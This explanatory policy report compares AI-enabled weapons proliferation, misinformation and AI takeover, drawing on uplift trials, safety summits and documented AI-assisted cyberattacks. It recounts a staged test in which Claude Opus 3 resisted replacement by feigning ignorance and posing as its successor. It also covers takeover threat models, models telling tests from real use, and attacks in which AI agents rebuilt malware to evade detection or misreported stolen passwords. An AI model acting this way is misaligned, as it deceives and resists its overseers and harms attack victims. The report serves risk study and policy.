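# Weapons Proliferation, Misinformation and AI Takeover: How the Risks Compare and Compete in Policy

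## What are the three risks being compared?

Weapons proliferation, misinformation and AI takeover are three harms that researchers and governments associate with general-purpose AI. This is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then perform many kinds of task, such as writing prose and computer code, generating images or operating other programs. In weapons proliferation and misinformation, people mostly do the harm and AI makes it easier. In an AI takeover, AI systems end up in control of decisions that people can no longer take back. Scientists, companies and officials disagree about which risk deserves attention first, and their views shape laws, testing programmes and research budgets.

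The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a common reference point. Governments initiated this scientific assessment at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The 2026 report reviews research published before December 2025, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It puts help with weapons and deliberate manipulation under "malicious use", and loss of control, which would include an AI takeover, under "malfunctions", alongside invented facts and faulty code.

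### Three cases

Weapons proliferation is the spread of the ability to make or use weapons to more people, groups or states. AI contributes to it if, for example, a chatbot brings someone with no laboratory training closer to starting a disease outbreak by explaining the science and working out why an attempt failed. In 2025, several AI companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out after testing that the models would meaningfully help such novices. Officials group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN. Tools for attacking computer systems raise the same problem because they also let more people cause damage.

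Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. It includes disinformation, which someone spreads on purpose to deceive. For example, a campaigner who wants voters in one district to stay at home could ask a model for several hundred posts, each in the voice of a different resident, all reporting that the polling stations have closed. Bengio and colleagues list a case in which nobody meant to deceive, where an AI system cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that did not exist. The glossary of the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 summit, however, reserves "misinformation" for content that people spread without harmful intent. The wide sense is more practical because readers seldom know why somebody posted a false claim.

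The would-be poisoner and the campaigner both engage in misuse, which means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Takeover need not involve any such person. The closest thing to an example is a staged test by Meinke and colleagues (2024), whose transcript Bengio and colleagues reprint. The researchers instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that its operators were about to shut it down and replace it. When the supposed managers asked what had happened to the new model, the system decided in its reasoning text to play dumb, then claimed in its reply to be the replacement. Nobody lost control of anything, and the researchers had supplied the motive, but the test showed on a small scale the behaviour that worries people, in which a system works against its operators and hides the fact.

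Outside the laboratory, the worry is that such behaviour would come from misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over decisions that people can no longer reverse. Laws and official documents more often use "loss of control", a broader term for AI systems operating outside human control, of which takeover is the extreme case. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

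### Uplift, frontier models and open weights

A person determined to cause an outbreak already has search engines, textbooks and published papers, so what matters is how much AI helps beyond these. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with AI than with other available tools, such as the internet. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task using the internet and 5 in 100 complete it using both the internet and an AI model. The uplift is three percentage points, or a factor of two and a half. Both figures are correct, but they leave very different impressions, especially when the starting chance is tiny.

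According to the UK government's 2023 discussion paper, it was unclear whether frontier models gave any more help than web search, because studies did not yet control for it. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues judged that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggested models helped substantially more than the internet alone, though larger studies still had to confirm this. Part of the uncertainty concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Someone may be unable to carry out a procedure even after a model explains it perfectly. Researchers also dispute whether AI mainly makes experienced attackers more efficient or enables novices to carry out attacks.

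The same measure applies to disinformation, with a different result. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can match human experts at writing persuasive text, but people could already produce disinformation cheaply, as the UK paper concedes. Uplift for a propagandist therefore has to come largely from volume, from tailoring messages to individuals and from newcomers who would not otherwise have tried. The measure does not apply to a takeover that no person is attempting, because there is no person whose chance of success AI could raise.

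Uplift depends on the model, and the strongest concerns are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set the summit's scope, defined them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Officials in 2023 had GPT-4 in mind, but a model with GPT-4's abilities would not qualify now. When four AI companies adopted the term that year, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. His criticism is fair, at least for the first two risks. A model that can help with a weapon keeps that ability after a better model appears, and the campaigner with the polling stations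 did not need the best model available.

The risks also depend on who can access a model. Some developers keep a model on their own servers, where they can monitor its use and cut off customers. Others release an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the numerical parameters set in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Researchers and poorly funded institutions benefit considerably from this, but the developer cannot recall the model, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and misuse becomes harder to trace. One policy approach, non-proliferation, tries to prevent harm by restricting who can obtain dangerous capabilities. Another, resilience, assumes that these capabilities will spread and strengthens society's defences, for instance through disease surveillance. Each open release of a capable model makes non-proliferation harder to sustain.

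### Four points of difference

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, profiles AI risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether a person or an AI system causes it, and whether cause leads linearly to effect. Adding reversibility and the state of the evidence gives a workable comparison.

| | Weapons proliferation | Misinformation | Takeover |
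|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A person or group, with AI as a tool | Usually a person; sometimes nobody intends it | AI systems, once people have given them access |
| How the harm arrives | One event at the end of a chain of steps | Accumulation, with occasional shocks | Sudden seizure or slow handover |
| Can people reverse it? | Not the deaths; they may contain an outbreak | Single false beliefs, yes; lost trust, with difficulty | No, by definition |
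| Observed by December 2025 | Expert-level help in tests; real use in cyberattacks | Real use, documented but not widespread | Early signs in tests, short of the abilities needed |

The weapons column is the tidiest. In Chin's profile CBRN harm is intentional, human and linear: a capable model exists, a malicious actor uses it, a weapon is released and many people die. (One entry looks wrong. Chin marks the reach of the harm as mostly confined to those directly involved, which would hardly be true of a pathogen.)

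The UK discussion paper describes two routes to AI takeover, which can combine. In the first, AI systems actively seek influence and reduce human control, either because a bad actor has told them to or because they have unintended goals. In the second, organisations hand decisions to software because it is cheaper or works better, without any system seizing control. The economy comes to depend on the software, and taking the decisions back eventually becomes too expensive. The paper compares this to climate change, which many people can see happening and still fail to stop. Chin accordingly treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks.

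A remedy for one kind of actor may therefore miss another. Identity checks on customers can obstruct a person who wants a pathogen, but they do nothing about an AI system that acts by itself. For that case, Chin lists measures such as better visibility into what AI agents do, meaning systems that act with little human supervision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for US policymakers, suggests asking anyone who proposes a measure whether it is aimed at a human, a human working with AI or an autonomous system.

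Reversibility separates the three risks less clearly than it seems to. Takeover is irreversible by definition, since a partial loss of control that people noticed and corrected would be called something else. The column therefore shows how bad a takeover would be, not how likely it is. There is some direct evidence that the harm from misinformation can be repaired. Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 people hold a short conversation with a model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later. But no single correction restores trust in elections or the press.

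Most disagreements start with the last row. Misinformation has the longest record of actual use, but there is little systematic data on how much harm it does. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons consists mainly of tests and company precautions, because an experiment measuring real weapons development would be dangerous and, in many places, illegal. By contrast, criminal and state-associated groups already use AI in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for takeover but were improving in relevant ones. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less informative. Their evidence ends in December 2025, and judgements about capabilities go out of date faster than judgements about motives or institutions.

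### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Commentators often describe misinformation, and perhaps weapons proliferation, as near-term risks and AI takeover as a long-term one. These labels conflate the timing of a possible harm with its size and the strength of the evidence for it.

How severe a risk is does not depend on how soon it might occur. Chin calls a risk catastrophic when the harm would be both serious and widespread, such as the deaths of several million people or a grave disturbance of the world's political and social order. A biological attack with a contagious agent could cause harm on that scale in the near term, without any AI system escaping control. Misinformation, supposedly a near-term harm, could in principle cause such a disturbance without the deaths, but only by accumulating over a long time. Existential risks are a narrower class that threaten human extinction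 or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The worst versions of takeover belong in this class, and an extreme pandemic might too.

It is also unsafe to assume that takeover is far off. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030, with acceleration possible if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The Federation of American Scientists describes one camp of analysts who expect very capable autonomous systems in the near future, and another who regard AI as a "normal" technology that firms and states will absorb over decades. Calling takeover a "long-term" risk implies a forecast that the first camp rejects, so it is clearer to state a date, a scale and the evidence separately.

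### The 2023 summit

Governments were discussing the risks together by November 2023, when the UK hosted ministers, AI companies, academics and civil society groups at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which contains the roundtable chairs' summaries of the first day, covers four categories of risk.

- **Misuse.** Participants thought that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, and that the risk would grow.
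- **Unpredictable advances.** Models would continue to surprise their makers, and nobody could withdraw an open model after discovering a dangerous capability in it.
- **Loss of control.** Existing systems were fairly easy to control, since they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning. The evidence was insufficient to rule out an existential threat from later ones, and the summary mentions restrictions or even a pause in some development.
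- **Integration into society.** This category held election disruption, together with crime, online safety and global inequality.

The second category is more a reason the other three are hard to forecast than a harm in itself. Those three correspond roughly to weapons, takeover and misinformation, though misinformation is grouped with many other social problems.

The summit did not give the three risks equal weight. Its scope document focused on misuse and loss of control and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international and domestic processes, though it stated that this was not meant to minimise them. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union joined, came closer to treating the risks together. One paragraph covers intentional misuse, unintended issues of control,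 cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

Even the meaning of "existential" was disputed. The third roundtable reported that current models posed no existential risk, while the fourth said that known systems posed societal risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Michael Frank quotes Vice President Kamala Harris asking, of an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?" Her remark was a mild version of the distraction argument, the claim that concern about takeover draws attention and resources from harms already occurring.

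The UK government's *Safety Testing Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes* (2023) records that on the second day governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models for national security, safety and societal risks. Testing for all three risks would therefore draw on the same testers. The risks compete because legislatures have time for only a few AI bills, money spent on one risk is not available for another, and governments have little testing capacity of their own. The UK paper acknowledged the shortage of testing capacity in 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists was still urging Washington to fix it in 2026. A team that spends the month before a model's release on questions about pathogens has less time to test whether the model deceives its operators or how well it writes propaganda.

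## Does AI help people make biological and chemical weapons?

AI models give good answers to hard questions about laboratory work with viruses, and novices who use them score better on such questions than novices with only a search engine. It is much less clear that this helps anyone in a laboratory. In the only large trial so far, novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices without it, though the trial used models from mid-2025. Nearly all the public evidence concerns biology. For chemical weapons, there is little beyond some history and AI developers' own assessments.

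### From intent to attack

An attacker has to get through roughly five stages: planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work that yields a small amount of the agent, production of enough of it in a stable form, and release. The difficulty of each stage depends on the agent.

AI helps most clearly with planning. Abi Olvera, a sceptic, accepts in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a language model can find obscure facts about a pathogen and connect ideas from different disciplines faster than any literature search. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that leading models could reliably write protocols for building viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. AI might also help people obtain materials, for instance by disguising an order's purpose, though the US has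 imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA (Homeland Security News Wire, *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*).

A novice in the laboratory mostly needs help understanding why an experiment failed, and most tests of AI models address this kind of help. Researchers have studied production and release far less. As of May 2026, no public study had assessed whether AI could help someone keep up production long enough to make a weapon at scale.

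The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and attacked the Tokyo subway with it in 1995, killing 13 or 14 people, depending on the count, and injuring many more. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, points out that the cult had not worked out how to release the agent effectively. Help with logistics might have made more difference to the cult than help with chemistry.

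An attacker must succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the chances at each stage multiplied together. The figures in this table are made up, with AI assumed to double the chance of success in planning and in laboratory work.

| | Planning | Materials | Laboratory | Production | Release | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.24% |
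| With AI | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 0.97% |
| Without AI, production nearly impossible | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.0008% |
| With AI, production nearly impossible | 60% | 30% | 60% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.003% |

AI quadruples the attacker's chance of success in both situations. When every stage is merely difficult, the chance rises from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 100. When production is nearly impossible, it rises only to about 1 in 31,000, so the fourfold gain makes little practical difference. An uplift figure for laboratory work alone therefore means little unless one also knows whether another stage is likely to stop the attacker.

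Olvera makes a similar argument with seven steps at 50% each, for a combined chance below 1%. This multiplication assumes a single try at each step. Someone in the first row of the table who made three independent tries at every stage would pass each one about 66% of the time and all five about 12% of the time. Real tries are not independent, because a novice who does not know why the first attempt failed will probably repeat the mistake. A model that diagnoses failures correctly could therefore add more than the table suggests.

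### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. At Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI models. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous biology requests. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools on their devices.

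The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a benign virus and measuring RNA. The organisers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

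The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With so few successes, two more in the AI group would have put it ahead.

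Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A panel of specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% and 27%. With the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against the large effect that many specialists expected, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

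The results for single tasks lean towards some benefit from AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But that comparison leaves out those who gave up, and they may have differed between the groups. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

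Because so few people had completed the harder tasks, the team later pooled all five in a Bayesian model, which uses results from each task and participant to inform estimates for the others. The team estimated that success at a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the registered outcome because the team added it afterwards, but 1.4 is the best single estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices. A gain of that size at each of five stages would compound to nearly sixfold. The estimates did not show such compounding across the three core tasks, where success at the whole sequence was 1.32 times as likely with AI.

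The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous project, and the team had simplified some of the work. But participants could not study at home, ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that the trial covers only one scenario, a novice working alone. He considers its measure of what novices can do without AI useful in itself, because specialists had disagreed about this and later trials now have a baseline.

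### Tests on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems that could be solved entirely on a computer. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI models. Another 47 had scientific training and could program, and each normally did one long task, either with AI or without it. Participants had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts working without it on three of the four problem sets for which the team had experts' scores.

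Thinking A.I.des' *Novice Uplift?* reports that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17% with AI. The multiple looks less dramatic next to these rates, since novices with AI still got roughly five in six problems wrong. Several of the tests ask people to pick every correct statement from a list, which makes lucky guesses rare and keeps the starting rate low. Even so, the confidence interval for the multiple lies entirely above 2.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

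The best known of the eight sets is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit also in Cambridge, developed it. According to Hindustan Times, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison with them needs some care. OpenAI's o3, which participants in both studies could use, had already outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities. Zhang and colleagues were more surprised that models alone often did better than novices using them, which meant the novices were missing much of the help the models could give.

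### Why the results diverge

The first difference between the two studies is who asks the questions. A test question written by an expert already contains the relevant details in the right terminology, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice what matters, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and people who used the models more did no better in cell culture than people who used them less. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

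*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a study for SecureBio and the think tank RAND, found from the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks that the models had caused part of the failure. Many readers had taken the trial as proof that a lack of tacit knowledge is what stops novices from making a virus.

The reanalysis focused on the DNA assembly task. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and the right method of joining them. This step is purely analytical, so it should suit a language model well. The original trial counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the correct ones. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of them correct, and the notebooks showed that they often went on to use the wrong ones. On the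 new count, 33 of the 60 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve eventually succeeded.

This changes the estimate of how hard the manual work was. Twelve of the 56 participants succeeded, or 21%, but only 29 could have, which raises the rate to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, since those who started with the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench anyway. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift. That is reasonable, but it is based on checking the models' advice on a computer, and how much better advice improves results in the lab is still disputed.

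The trial's detailed results don't fit neatly with a simple account of tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which was expected to be hard to learn without a teacher because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye. It was also the task where AI helped most. In DNA assembly, where the decisive choice could be made on a computer, the AI group was ahead at every recorded step except the last, successful completion. Tacit skill did matter in handling liquids. So few people could meet the original standard that the organisers had to add an easier one on the second day.

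### What the developers have concluded

AI companies have assessed this risk without waiting for laboratory trials. OpenAI now rates its leading models "High" for biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Anthropic uses two thresholds. The lower, CB-1, covers significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached it. The higher, CB-2, covers novel weapons. In the June 2026 system card (the safety document published with a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2.

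These ratings are precautionary, like the extra safeguards of 2025, and nobody has shown that a novice made a weapon with a model's help. Companies have reasons to understate or overstate the risk, since safeguards irritate paying scientists, while a reputation for dangerous capability can make a product seem more impressive.

Anthropic's tests with trained biologists are more informative than the labels. Hindustan Times reports that people with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology than colleagues who had only the internet. Yet every protocol contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas, and one evaluator wrote that Mythos had proposed steps "which would actually guarantee failure". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason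 University who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, sees a general problem in that users who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. Bad advice is therefore more of an obstacle to novices than to experts, who can catch some errors. Righetti thinks the question most in need of study is whether AI helps teams of experts design something new. That is also the hardest question to test, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and the research could itself be dangerous.

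Safeguards have become stricter. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used models from 2025, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. By September 2026 Anthropic was passing most biology and chemistry requests made to its Fable model to the older Opus 4.8, according to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*, and the leading developers were vetting users who wanted advanced capabilities. Anthropic also reported that month on pathogen requests it had blocked. A vaccine researcher and a poisoner may make the same request, so such reports are weak evidence of how many attackers there are or how far they would have got.

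Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told The Irish Times that a complete test of whether AI helps people make biological weapons is out of the question. Even making the components would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Microsoft researchers designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences to test how well suppliers screen orders, but they were warned that making the sequences might look like weapons development, and did not make any. Government involvement, such as the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, may allow more sensitive experiments. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, sees no scientific consensus yet on how large the risk is.

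### Biological design models

Biological design models are a concern as well as chatbots. They learn from data about genes and proteins rather than mainly from text, and they can predict a protein's structure, propose new proteins or estimate a mutation's effects. Medical researchers use them to develop drugs and vaccines, but they could one day help make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. That would increase the maximum harm possible. A chatbot that explains known methods mainly increases the number of people who might be able to cause the harm that is already possible.

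Some evidence already suggests that such models can design working organisms. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used them to compose complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses attack *E. coli*, not people, and designing a human pathogen would be a large step further. The article also reports that a comparatively small model, trained further on good biological data, can do this kind of work. Rules that single out AI models by the computing power behind them could therefore miss such a model.

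Until now, the expertise these tools require has limited who can use them. The Transformer article's author, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, and could make little of the results. A chatbot that operates the tools for the user might remove that obstacle. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports RAND's tests of this with seven leading models as agents. Many of the models chose a suitable tool for a stated function about 80% of the time, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario. They could also operate two design tools, though most did so inconsistently and often mishandled data. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, so even an expert may find it hard to know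 what to tell the agent.

Closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, often refused these tasks or were stopped by a filter when the tasks involved viral proteins or other sensitive targets. People can run open-weight models without such filters, though these models are less capable than the best closed ones. Most of the design tools are open-source and have no safeguards. RAND's study covered only the first steps of using them, and someone must still make the organism a tool predicts and test whether it works. Design tools therefore add much more to the long-run danger from skilled, well-equipped groups than to the danger from lone novices like those in the trials.

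### Few attackers, and newer models

Sceptics point out that people rarely attempt such attacks. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, so the number of people with relevant knowledge has grown steadily, but attacks have not increased with it. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use a bioweapon. Aum Shinrikyo had both the motive and the chemical expertise, and it still fell well short of its aims.

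Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that few people have so far had both the motive and the skill, because people who earn doctorates have careers to protect. AI could give some of the same ability to people who are angry but otherwise unremarkable, and he fears that there are many of them. The invented figures from earlier show why the number of attackers matters. If each attempt had a 0.24% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 22% chance of producing at least one success. At 0.97% per attempt, that chance would be about 62%. With a single attempt, it stays below 1% either way. No one knows how many people would try if it became easier, and past attacks are only a partial guide because they happened when trying was hard.

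The argument from tacit knowledge is also weaker than it was. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, answer that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial suggests that novices can acquire some of these skills in eight weeks, with or without AI. It did not test whether they could produce a dangerous agent in quantity or release it, and the sceptics' case remains strongest for these stages.

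Their other main piece of evidence, the trial itself, is becoming outdated, because four new frontier models with better biological capabilities appeared in the six months before Active Site published its results. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, thinks its findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. But he also told Hindustan Times that the newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences, one of the errors that held participants back. More accurate advice should raise the chance of success in laboratory work. Its effect on the whole chain is likely to be smaller, and forecasters seem to agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a hypothetical future trial showing a fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak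 caused by people.

Trials cannot easily keep up with model releases. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies usually allow days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker computer tests that companies apply to every model. He would accept the wait for trial results only for models that a company can restrict again after release, which excludes open-weight models. Active Site has planned a follow-up trial, with results due by the end of 2026.

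## Does AI spread cyberattack and other weapons capabilities?

AI is already spreading the ability to attack computer systems. The evidence for this is stronger than for biological weapons because it includes real victims as well as tests. The evidence for other weapons is weaker. Militants in Nigeria have used chatbots to improve their explosives and tactics, and engineers have used them to write software for missiles and drones, but nobody has measured how much the chatbots helped.

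Software weapons avoid most of the obstacles that stop a would-be poisoner. They require only a computer and a connection, not materials that a supplier could refuse to ship. Copying one is free, so a single skilled programmer can equip thousands of unskilled people, whereas everyone who wants a virus has to grow it. An attack program also usually succeeds or fails within seconds, while a novice whose cells die may wait days to find out and never learn why. An AI model can read the program's error, change the code and try again, so it can do much of the work itself. In a laboratory, it can only advise the person doing the experiment.

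An attacker still has to get into the target, go unnoticed there, and turn the access into money or intelligence. A software weapon can also stop working overnight if the maker of the target program fixes the flaw it exploits and users install the fix.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber ability with short problems that each require finding and exploiting a weakness in a single system. It also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attack has many stages that depend on one another. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

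Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network in the cyber range The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On short expert-level problems, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. By May, a newer version of the model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. No earlier model had finished the second range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank these models against one another, but a year earlier no model came close to these results.

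The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. The model started with network access, no security staff or software responded to its attacks, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has network access, but that the tests cannot show whether it could defeat well-defended ones.

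To track progress, AISI estimates how long each short problem takes a human expert, then works out the length of problem at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and in May AISI could not yet tell whether this was a single jump or a lasting change of pace.

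The direction of the trend is more certain than its exact rate. Only six of AISI's problems take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can no longer be used to measure the limit of its ability. Experts timed just over a third of the problems, and the other lengths are estimates. Still, leaving out any one of the earlier models moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate data on software tasks imply 4.2 months.

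### Recorded attacks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports about 30 targets and a handful of confirmed breaches. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from surveying a network to breaking in. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

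The group relied mostly on security tools that anyone can download, and its advantage came from having a model run them against many targets at once. It had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The 80 to 90% figure measures effort and doesn't show how much worse the group would have done without AI. Anthropic is its only source.

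A second, longer account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. By then the company was finding the same way of working among very different attackers:

- A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malicious software and, if they did, rebuilt it until they no longer did.
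- Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion gang ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work.
- One French-speaking activist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and got inside at least 14. From the stolen data this person built a site where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name.
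- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran automated searches for unknown flaws in network equipment. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

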